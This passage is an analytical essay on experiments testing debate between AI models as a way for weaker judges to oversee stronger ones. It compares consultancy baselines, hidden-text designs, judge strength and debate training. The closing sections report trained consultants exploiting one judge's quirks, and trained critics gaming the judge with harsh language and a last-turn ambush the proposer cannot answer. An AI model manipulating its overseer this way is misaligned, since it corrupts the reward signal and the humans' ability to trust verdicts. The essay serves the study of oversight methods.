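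Consultancy is a reasonable comparison for that purpose, but it is easier to beat than an ordinary assistant would be. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores exactly 50 per cent, because the experimenters make the consultant wrong half the time, whereas the same judge would score 80 per cent with an assistant that was right 80 per cent of the time. This partly explains why GPT-4-Turbo judged consultancies so badly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 per cent of the time.

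Consultancy can also leave judges less accurate than before. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after a session with AI systems. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Final accuracy was about ten points higher with debate than with consultancy, although debate had raised it by only about seven points.

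### Five changes at once

The table sets out the main differences between the four studies. The last two rows give the judges' accuracy.

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Khan and colleagues, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's view of the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
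| Turns | 1 | 2 | Judge decides (2.7 on average) | 3 |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 arguments |
| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes | In some debates |
| Main comparison | Story and quotations | Story and quotations | Consultancy | Consultancy |
| Accuracy with comparison | 72–74% | 74.8% | 74% | 78% |
| Accuracy with debate | 68–72% | 72.2% | 84% | 88% |

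The later studies, in the two right-hand columns, show that debate can beat consultancy on questions like these. Defenders of debate can cite them to argue that the early tests were at fault. But five conditions changed between the failures and the successes, so we can't tell from the successes which change mattered, or whether the old conditions were defects.

Some researchers varied one condition at a time. Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without questions from the judge, and human judges were equally accurate in both. The questions therefore probably don't explain the later successes.

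The number of turns doesn't seem to explain them either. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and their language-model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge did as well with one turn as with two. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference on code and logic problems with no hidden text.

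These results all come from language-model judges. They also don't quite address an idea from Michael and colleagues, who thought that open-ended debates might keep debaters honest because a lie could always be exposed in another round, even if the judge never asked for one. No study in this series tested that idea separately.

The debaters' skill probably has some effect, since Khan and colleagues found that human judges were less accurate when the debaters were weaker models. But based on the ratings of their work, the freelance writers of 2022 were not obviously poor debaters.

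That leaves the hidden text and the comparison. Some evidence suggests that hiding the text matters. In earlier work, Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten sets of questions, using the same model as judge and debaters and giving them all the same information. On nine of the sets, the judge did worse than the model did with ordinary prompting. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also covers tasks without a hidden text.

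If debate helps judges only when they cannot see the source, then calling their access to it a fault in the 2022 tests is odd. Many supervisors will have the relevant documents but little time to read them, as the Mechanical Turk workers did. Defenders could fairly reply that a quick look will be less useful when the source is a million lines of code. The early negative results would then apply only where skimming is informative, but they wouldn't be mistakes.

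The choice of baseline may matter just as much. In 2022, the researchers compared debate to a baseline in which judges saw quotations without arguments. Neither later team tested human judges this way. Khan and colleagues did test GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, and it was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The 2022 judges also did slightly better with quotations alone than with both.

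The early and late results may therefore not conflict. The 2022 studies found that arguments did not help a judge who already had quotations from both sides, while the later studies found that two opposing experts helped a judge more than one expert did.

### Quotations and arguments

In 91 per cent of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge, who had never seen the story, began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. Almost any genuine passage from the story could help a judge improve on that, so part of the gain in these studies may come simply from showing judges some of the text.

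The figures from Khan and colleagues give a rough idea of how large that part is. Human judges scored 60 per cent with no help, 78 per cent with a consultant and 88 per cent with debate. About 18 points of the 28-point gain came with a single consultant, who was lying half the time, and the other ten came with the addition of an opponent. In a survey during the project, 81 per cent of the 16 judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. The researchers found that the honest side had chosen its quotations poorly in 67 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong.

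But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. In the 2023 study, human consultants revealed 5.8 per cent of the story on average and debaters only 3.5 per cent, yet judges did better with debate. It seems to matter who chooses the quotations. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that would settle the question, and Michael and colleagues found that this happened in 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote that passage.

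An opponent might help the judge by supplying missing evidence or by refuting false claims. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes comparisons that help separate the two. With a single consultant, the judge scored 68 per cent. Averaging the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, raised this to 72 per cent. When the judge read both consultants' speeches together, it scored 75 per cent, although neither consultant had seen the other's speeches. Full debate reached 77 per cent. So seven of the nine points that debate gained over a single consultant appeared without any rebuttal.

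This fits poorly with Irving and colleagues' core idea, which was that debate would work by making lies easy to refute. The results mostly support a weaker claim, that judges do better when they see the best evidence for both answers. However, the comparison used fairly small trained models and a language-model judge. Skilled human debaters may refute each other more effectively, and no judge in the 2023 study saw both sides without rebuttals.

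Defenders could also say that competing over quotations *is* debate. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the players could only reveal pixels, which still helped the judge. I think this is fair, but the successes would then confirm only that competition helps when judges can rely on the evidence itself, such as pixels or verified quotations. Khan and colleagues say that their results are limited to such settings. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

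A claim that something is absent from the story does seem to need an opponent. In one question from the two-turn study, about what mattered most to an alien ship, the wrong answer involved bounty hunters. The honest writer replied that the story never mentions any, which no quotation can prove. A judge who has the story can search it for bounty hunters, but a judge who doesn't can only notice that the other side hasn't quoted a passage about them, even though its case needs one. With a single consultant, the lack of such a passage would be much weaker evidence.

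### What a hidden text stands for

Researchers hide the text to imitate a judge who knows less than the AI systems. Michael and colleagues argue that withholding the story resembles real oversight more closely than letting the judge skim it, because future systems will know a great deal that their supervisors don't. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) adds that a judge without the text has to rely on the quality of the arguments alone. That is an overstatement, since the judges also had quotations and apparently relied on them heavily. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the judge in these experiments "artificially limited" and treats simulating a realistic gap between judge and AI as the core difficulty for such studies.

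The defence is plausible, but it works only if missing knowledge resembles a missing document in several ways:

- **Debaters can show the relevant knowledge in pieces that the judge can trust.** A story can be quoted exactly. Khan and colleagues point out that a model may know things it learned in training and can't easily cite.
- **The judge understands the evidence on seeing it.** Anyone who reads English can follow a line from a science-fiction story. A line from a proof may mean nothing to a judge who doesn't know the mathematics.
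- **A small amount of evidence is enough.** Judges of human debates needed only 3.5 per cent of the story. Michael and colleagues doubt that this would work for an expert's intuition, which may rest on thousands of cases and have no short justification.
- **The judge has no strong opinion beforehand.** Nobody has firm views about a story they have never read, but many people have firm and false views about medicine or economics.

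If the defence is right, debate should also help people who lack knowledge rather than a document. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this without hiding any text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, including the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges were recruited online, and about half held a false general belief about the subject. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

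This supports the defence only weakly. The debate group started below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce, so people who guessed again would have improved a little. Judging by the percentages, the groups had about 90 and 80 people, and the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance. After the debate, the judges were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 16 per cent for judges in the better debates of the hidden-text studies.

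### Scoring the two rescues

Lakatos's test, in the form of the four questions, gives different verdicts on the two main rescues in this series.

The claim that debate needs more turns was a reasonable way to explain the first failure, but it failed when tested. It predicted that rebuttals would make judges more accurate than opening arguments had, which a sceptic would not have expected. It also came from the original proposal, in which debaters take turns, rather than from a search through many versions. Debate had no track record to support this explanation, so the researchers were right to test it promptly. However, they didn't say what result would make them give up on debate, and after the second failure they suggested that it might still help with highly technical tasks.

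Michael and colleagues later revived the claim in a different form, with open-ended debates instead of a fixed number of turns. Their experiment succeeded, but it also used the hidden text, the stronger debaters and the new comparison, so the success can't be attributed to the open-ended format alone. The revised claim has not yet passed a test that separates the format's effect from those of the other changes.

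The hidden-text rescue has done better. It led researchers to expect that debate would beat consultancy when judges depended on the experts for information, and two teams confirmed this with human judges. However, a sceptic who attributed debate's whole advantage to quotations from both sides would have expected the same result. The more telling prediction is that judges will gain just as much when they lack knowledge rather than a text, but there is little evidence for that so far.

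Neither team simply reported the best result from a long search. Khan and colleagues adjusted their methods over seven preliminary batches, then tested them on questions the judges had not seen. They tuned the debaters to win rather than to make the judge accurate, and selected judges without checking their accuracy. Their choice of task is harder to separate from the results. They recommended QuALITY for testing debate partly because debate had not helped in the settings without hidden information that they tried. A success on QuALITY therefore can't show that QuALITY is a fair model of oversight.

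By 2023 the two null results had weakened the already limited evidence for debate. The later successes strengthen it, but mainly for cases where debaters can quote evidence that the judge trusts. No paper in the series specified a result that would count against hiding the text from judges as a stand-in for a gap in knowledge. A reasonable choice would be finding, in several large experiments, that debate doesn't help judges who can read everything the debaters can but know much less about the subject.

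## Blaming weak models and weak judges

When debate fails on questions where the judge can see everything the debaters see, its defenders can't blame a badly chosen text, so they usually say that the models argued too poorly or that the judge was too weak to follow them. Either explanation could be right. But if the only evidence that the judges in the contract-law study were weak is that debate didn't help them, calling them weak only restates the null result.

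To blame a failure on a weak model or judge, a team needs to measure the weakness independently of that failure. For example, it could ask debaters to find the errors in answers known to be wrong, or test the judge before any debate begins. Several studies from 2024 to 2026 include such measurements, though the researchers didn't always take them for this purpose.

### A prover that barely changed

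In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models in prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to counter obfuscated arguments. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the subclaim whose probability it predicts is furthest off and splits that one. This repeats until a subclaim is simple enough for a stronger outside model to check. Training should make the estimator's probabilities more accurate and the prover better at exposing errors in them.

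The claims were answers to QuALITY questions. Both roles started as copies of a Llama model with about one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Guan and Hou also ran versions with three and eight billion parameters.

The models learned almost nothing. The estimator's accuracy on true-or-false subclaims stayed near 0.6, with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities close to 0.5 at every step, even though it could read the passage.

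The most informative measurement is the prover's KL divergence from its starting model, which measures how far training has changed the probabilities of its possible outputs. For the one-billion-parameter model, this divergence stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou think that a prover with no training would probably have behaved much the same.

The experiment was therefore, in effect, an inference-only study of a small model, and it can't show what trained provers do. The theory says that if provers pursue the reward, they do best by arguing honestly. This prover didn't noticeably pursue the reward, so the results would probably have looked the same if the rules had rewarded lying. The abstract describes agents that converge to degenerate strategies, but this prover hardly moved from its starting point, so it didn't converge.

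This failure does count against a more practical claim, that ordinary reinforcement learning will get small models to play this game well. Several things could explain it. Training updated the prover only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in 100 iterations, and penalised it for moving away from the starting model. The method also compares several attempts and makes the better ones more likely, so it has very little to reinforce if all the attempts are incoherent and the rewards are mostly noise.

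Guan and Hou give two accounts of the failure that are hard to reconcile. In their discussion, they call the problems "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". They mean that incentives that would work on ideal players don't give a language model a signal it can learn from. But the first limitations they list as probable contributors are the size of the models and the shortage of computing power. They also warn against reading their results as a refutation of prover-estimator debate.

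The two larger models come closest to testing the effect of scale. The failure persisted as the models grew eightfold, which is some evidence that size wasn't the whole problem. But eight billion parameters is still small, and the run at that size took four days to complete 120 iterations. To show that the cause was structural, the researchers would need models that performed each role well separately but still failed to learn when they played together. Guan and Hou propose much of this as future work, including training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate.

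It is therefore fair to say that these models were too weak. Their incoherent subclaims show this directly, whether or not the protocol is sound. But nobody has yet shown that stronger models would have learned.

### Which judges count

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) shows how easily researchers can discount a judge whose results are inconvenient, though its models are far behind today's. A team at Google DeepMind had two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debate 128 questions from each of nine datasets. For three datasets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. For the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the debaters and the judge had the same information.

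Debate beat consultancy throughout. Since consultancy is easy to beat, the team also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. When there was a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone | The team's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse | Probably too weak to learn much from the debate |
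| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) | Relevant to oversight |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No reliable difference (p = 0.1) | Relevant to oversight |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse | No gap between judge and debaters |

Setting Gemini Pro 1.5 aside is reasonable, because a judge identical to the debaters isn't a weaker supervisor, and that was clear before the results came in. Setting Gemma 7B aside is harder to justify. It also scored lowest on general benchmarks, so its weakness was real, but the team hadn't specified how capable a judge needed to be. If Gemma had gained from debate, they would presumably have counted it as a success.

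The hidden-article questions provide a partial check. Gemma 7B did best on them when it read the article itself, so it could learn from a text. It apparently couldn't learn from a debate between two models, since it did no better with a debate that quoted the article than with no help.

The DeepMind team suggested that this kind of failure occurs because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates. If so, practice at judging should help. The team found that showing the judge six worked examples made no significant difference, and that asking it to reason step by step made no difference or slightly lowered its accuracy. These easier tests gave the explanation no support, but they didn't involve training a model to judge, which the team recommended as a next step.

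The study also examined whether the debaters were too weak, by comparing five that differed in how often they persuaded the judge. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts on questions about an article hidden from the judge. On the other text questions there was no clear trend, so these data give little reason to think better debaters would have turned the mixed results into successes.

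### A condition that researchers can measure

Calling a model or judge "too weak" would be a much better explanation if it came with a number. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, May 2026) proposes something close to this.

In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution to a problem. A critic says whether it is correct, and the two then discuss it. The judge, a weaker model, decides whether to approve the solution. In the comparison condition, a consultant writes a solution and defends it without a critic. Nothing is hidden from the judge. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids.

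The team scored judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising incorrect ones. A judge who approves everything therefore scores poorly. If 60.8 per cent of solutions are correct, that judge has an accuracy of 60.8 per cent but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked claims, consultancy | Judge checked claims, debate |
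|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first gain falls to 7.3 points when the judge gets a simpler prompt, so the successful pairings gained between about 7 and 16 points. The other two pairings showed no reliable difference. Those experiments were large enough that their results make a gain of more than three to five points unlikely, so they are more informative than many null results.

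According to the team, debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". For this, the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing.

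In one transcript, the gpt-oss judge failed to check the critic's counterexample. The proposer's code printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge produced a table in which the code had a special rule for 0, though the code had no such rule, and approved the code. By contrast, when a critic told the larger Qwen judge that some code accepted impossible totals, the judge worked out the true minimum and tried an input that neither debater had mentioned.

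A defender of debate needs auxiliary hypotheses that researchers can test without using the judge's verdicts on debates. One such hypothesis is that the critic assesses solutions more accurately than the judge. To test it, researchers need only each model's verdicts on a sample of solutions whose correctness they know. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, they have a reason to expect a null result before they get one.

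The judge's habit of checking is harder to separate from the failure. The team measured it by having Claude Opus review transcripts from the same experiments, and hadn't yet compared Opus's ratings with a person's. The percentages in the table also cover only verdicts that were correct. The drop from 82 to 31 per cent is too large to be sampling error, but it describes how the judge behaved in debates that had already failed. To use checking as a predictor, the team would have to measure it in a pilot study and then run the main experiment on other problems.

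The same paper contains a good example of a separate check on a different excuse. In the team's earlier work on the BigCodeBench benchmark, the judge approved 90 per cent of wrong solutions when it saw a debate, compared with 30 per cent when it saw only the solution. The team blamed faulty problems, then audited all 1,140 tasks and found faults in 646. The audit found nine of ten faults that members of the public had already reported, without using their reports. This is evidence, independent of the debates, that the problems were faulty, but only new debates on the corrected tasks could show that the faults had caused the failure.

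### Fitting a condition to five results

The team seems to have found its condition after seeing which pairings gained. They also considered the judge's general ability and the gap between how well a model solves problems and how well it checks solutions, but neither distinguished the pairings that gained from those that didn't. They describe their statistical tests as exploratory and warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law.

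With only five results, a measurement that has nothing to do with whether debate works can still seem to explain the two failures. There are ten ways to choose two pairings from five, so such a measurement has a one-in-ten chance of giving the two failures the lowest scores. If researchers try three independent measurements of this kind, the chance that at least one does this is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The kind of task could also explain the results, since both puzzle pairings gained but only one of the three code pairings did.

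The critic's lead is a more believable condition for success than a random measurement because there is an obvious reason for it to matter, but the condition may be nearly trivial. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's assessment scored within three points of the critic. A judge that simply copied the critic would match its score, and would therefore improve on its own unaided score by exactly the critic's lead. If most judges do something like this, the condition follows almost automatically from the scores, and would apply to any method that shows the judge a better model's verdict.

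The core idea is meant to achieve more than having a judge copy the critic. Such a judge supervises the proposer only as well as the critic does, and has no protection if the critic lies. The critic in these experiments had no assigned side and could agree with the proposer. The team also says that its condition doesn't carry over neatly to debates in which each side must defend an assigned answer, so defenders can't use it, as it stands, to explain away null results from ordinary debates.

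### What the mathematics runs added

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) reports results on three collections of competition mathematics. The team could have used this fresh data to test the condition by measuring the critics and judges on a sample of the problems, predicting which pairings would gain, and then running the debates. The paper describes no such prediction, and its tables don't include the critics' own scores on mathematics.

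| Proposer and critic / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Judge sees the solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

The team counts the first two pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy by a reliable margin. Unsurprisingly, the larger Qwen pairing gained again and the smaller one again did not. The gpt-oss pairing's gain is more interesting because that pairing had gained nothing on code. The original condition could explain the change if the gpt-oss critic leads its judge in mathematics but not in programming, which the team could easily check.

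Instead, their summary says that debate helps when the judge is above "a capabilities threshold", which they later say depends on the domain. They still mention the critic's advantage, but they don't give the threshold's value for any domain. An unspecified threshold that varies by domain is compatible with gpt-oss gaining on mathematics and not on code, and it would have been compatible with the reverse. By Popper's rule this is a step backwards, since the claim about the critic's advantage could at least have turned out to be wrong.

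The last column of the table suggests a simpler reading, that consultancy hurt the gpt-oss judge and debate didn't help it. That judge did as well with the solution alone as after a debate, and worse after consultancy, which often led judges to approve wrong answers. Only the larger Qwen judge did better with a debate than without help.

Elasky and colleagues also report a result that weakens the second half of their condition. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on hard problems, where the judge would have done worse anyway. But the researchers conclude that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to check for themselves. In May they had reported that the same judge checked claims in 98 per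 cent of the correct verdicts they reviewed after debates on code. Perhaps it checked only superficially and still agreed with the critic.

The mathematics results also call for caution because the team graded the new problems by their final answers. They had left mathematics out of the May paper because a final answer can be right even when the critic has accepted a crucial step without checking it. They had corrected the labels in one collection, but that doesn't show whether the critic checked each crucial step. A reader of the June post raised another concern, that macro-F1 favours debate because it rewards judges who approve and reject in balanced proportions. The team answered this well by recalculating the results with measures that don't have this bias. The same five combinations of pairing and subject still gained. In plain accuracy, the gains on mathematics were 2.5 points for the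 larger Qwen pairing and 5.0 for gpt-oss.

### Changing only the judge

If a judge was too weak to use a debate, a stronger judge should get more out of the same transcript. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports this experiment for the larger Qwen pairing on code. The arguments stayed the same, but the 122-billion-parameter model that had written them replaced the original judge. The judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while its score after debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage fell from 14 points to about 3 because the stronger judge needed a critic less.

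Debate was already working for that pairing, so swapping the judge in one of the failed pairings would be a better test of the excuse. The team tried this with the smaller Qwen pairing, but the new judge got stuck repeating itself so often that they didn't report its scores.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that weak judges got very little from debate. The experiment used expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. After a debate, small judge models chose the right answer 49.2 per cent of the time on average, about the same as picking between the two answers at random. They did better, at 57.0 per cent, when they read arguments that the two models had made separately.

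One study compared debate with its own protocol, in which the two models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their positions. With the weakest judges, the new protocol beat debate by 6.3 points. With two stronger groups of judges, debate was ahead by about three points. Since the arguing models were the same throughout, this is more direct evidence that weak judges can make debate perform worse.

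However, the ranking of the judges is shaky. Jiang and colleagues ranked them separately for each set of questions, by their unaided scores. On one set, GPT-4o-mini scored 24.6 per cent and Gemma-3-4B scored 26.2 per cent, a difference of two questions out of 126. With debate, GPT-4o-mini scored 63.9 per cent and Gemma-3-4B scored 50.0 per cent, so the judge ranked as weaker gained more from the debates.

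The Qwen experiment and this one are compatible if a judge can be too weak to follow a debate or too strong to need one. The 2024 DeepMind results fit this pattern, since the weakest and strongest judges both did worse with debate. The pattern may well be real, but it gives defenders of debate two excuses for a null result instead of one, since they can blame either the judge's weakness or its strength. To make the claim testable, they would have to state before an experiment the range of judge strength in which they expect debate to help.

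### People who knew less and gained more

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues makes it harder to blame weak judges. They asked judges for an answer before and after the debate, so they could tell how much each judge already knew. Their human experiments produced 507 judgements under five conditions, including 92 from people who judged a debate alone and 80 from people who questioned a consultant. People became more accurate after a debate, but not after consultancy.

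Only a small part of this improvement seems to have come from people guessing again. In the debate group, 54 people started with the wrong answer and 38 with the right one. If they had all guessed again, about 27 would have switched from wrong to right and 19 from right to wrong. Instead, 19 switched from wrong to right and only 4 from right to wrong. With consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

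The same debates did much less for language models. These are the results for models that the researchers hadn't instructed to hold any particular belief:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
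| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |

Only the changes for people, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-5.2 were statistically reliable. The stronger models had little room to improve, because their training data probably included many of the facts. Lack of room to improve can't explain why Gemma-3-4B did so much worse. It was more accurate than the people before the debate and less accurate afterwards.

A judge's knowledge of the subject is therefore a poor guide to whether it can use a debate. Anyone who says a judge was too weak has to say what it was weak at, since knowing the answer and telling a good argument from a bad one are different abilities. Carro and colleagues tested the judges' knowledge before each debate and relied on general benchmarks for the models' wider abilities. They suggest that the smaller models were worse at evaluating arguments. This is plausible, but so far the main evidence is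 that debate didn't help those models. Researchers could test the explanation separately by giving the judges arguments with known flaws.

The researchers also instructed some model judges to hold true or false beliefs about the subject. When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 per cent. The researchers had told these judges to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to change it if the arguments were good enough. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability.

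The human judges knew little about the subjects, yet they gained more from debate than any of the models in the table. This gives defenders of debate some evidence that null results from model judges understate what debate does for people. It also makes it harder for them to blame a null result from human judges on the judges' ignorance.

Both arguments depend on how far results from this task generalise. Judges chose between two short factual statements, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only supported research into them. They didn't have to follow a long chain of reasoning or trace what a program does. A person who can use a debate about aviation history might understand a debate about code as poorly as the gpt-oss judge.

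The difference between people and models also matters for the original proposal. Training a model through debate takes a very large number of verdicts, and paying people for all of them would be slow and expensive, so a developer would probably use a model for most of the judging. The model judge's weakness would then be an essential condition, and the developer would have to fix it before training begins.

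## Blaming the lack of training

In most of the experiments described so far, nobody had trained the debaters to win debates. Defenders of debate can therefore say that these studies never tested the 2018 proposal, which was for a training method. The proposal came before any null results, so the defenders didn't invent this explanation to explain those results away.

The explanation assumes that training changes how debaters behave, and there is good evidence that it does. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a critic that was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, right or wrong. A critic given more combative instructions ended up behaving the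 same way. An inference-only study of the first critic would have found it more willing to concede than it was after training.

This evidence shows that prompted debaters are a poor guide to trained ones, but it doesn't show that training makes debate work. Defenders of debate also need to predict that a model trained through debate will do better than one trained with the same judge and no opponent. A sceptic who thinks the opponent adds nothing would expect no difference.

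### A new measure of success

Inference-only studies usually measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict, while the training studies of 2026 mainly measure how often the trained model's own answer is right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. A developer would keep only the model's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic matters only through its effect on that answer. They accept that the critic may lie, and compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the truth.

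The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 76 per cent of the time. Now suppose a harsh critic persuades the judge to accept only 10 per cent of correct answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones. Its verdicts are now right only 45 per cent of the time. But a correct answer is now five times as likely as a wrong one to be rewarded, compared with less than three times before, so training can still push the model towards correct answers.

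Training would be slow, though. If the model made eight independent attempts at each question, the judge would reject all eight on more than half of the questions, and the model would learn nothing from those.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, makes the same point about its own experiments. The judge's accuracy doesn't have to rise, as long as its verdicts are informative on average. A judge might therefore give a useful reward even if debate doesn't improve its measured accuracy. This weakens an argument from Carro and colleagues, who concluded that debate's failure to help weaker model judges raises concerns about fully automated training, though their concern is still reasonable.

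The new measure also suits the original proposal, which was meant to produce models that answer honestly. But it became the main measure only after years of mixed results on the old one, and having two measures gives debate two chances to succeed. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the main measure before the experiment and reporting both.

The judge's accuracy still matters for another reason. Researchers can calculate the accuracy of a model's answers only when they know the right ones, so a developer who uses debate because nobody knows them has to rely on the judge. If its verdicts are wrong more often than not, the judge may still be a source of reward, but no one could use its verdicts to decide whether a particular answer is safe to use.

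### Training with the old measure

The first two projects to train language models for debate kept the old measure. In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan reported an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, because in earlier attempts the models had failed to engage with each other. The more strongly the judge favoured a debater's answer, the more reward the debater received.

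The trained debaters won more often than earlier versions of themselves. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers, which raised its accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. Another judge trained on the same training questions without the arguments stayed at about 67 per cent, so the trained judge had learned something about evaluating arguments.

However, stronger debaters did not make any given judge much more accurate, which was the result that mattered most for the training explanation. Radhakrishnan thought that the limited capability of current models was a more likely cause than the lack of training.

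*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* gives some reason to doubt that diagnosis. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained to debate a Llama model with eight billion parameters, which was probably less capable than Claude 2. During training, its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. When they trained models as consultants instead, the models became more persuasive but the judge became no more accurate.

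The debaters and consultants also learned different habits. By the end of training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as at the start. The consultants seemed to quote less, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters who did best with the team's judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

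This is a success for the training explanation, because a sceptic had no reason to expect training to help in debate but not in consultancy. Weak models can't be the whole reason for the 2023 result, although the two studies differed in other ways. For example, Arnesen and colleagues used two turns and first trained their debaters on transcripts of earlier debates.

But both studies hid the text from the judge, and debate had already beaten consultancy in that setting without any training. The failures that most needed explaining came from tasks where the judge could see everything. Three projects in 2026 trained models on such tasks or simulated the training.

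### Better answers and worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. One copy acted as the proposer and another as the critic, and a smaller Llama model judged whether each solution was valid. In a longer version, the proposer could reply to the critic, and the critic then responded.

The team predicted beforehand that training on the true answers would do best, training the proposer against the judge without a critic would do worst, and debate would fall in between. The results followed this order with the Llama judge. With the larger Qwen model as judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge could already grade the solutions almost perfectly.

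Debate succeeded by the new measure, because the proposer's answers improved, but failed by the old one, because the judge's verdicts got worse. After about 50 steps of the longer version, the Llama judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It had also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack the solution in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

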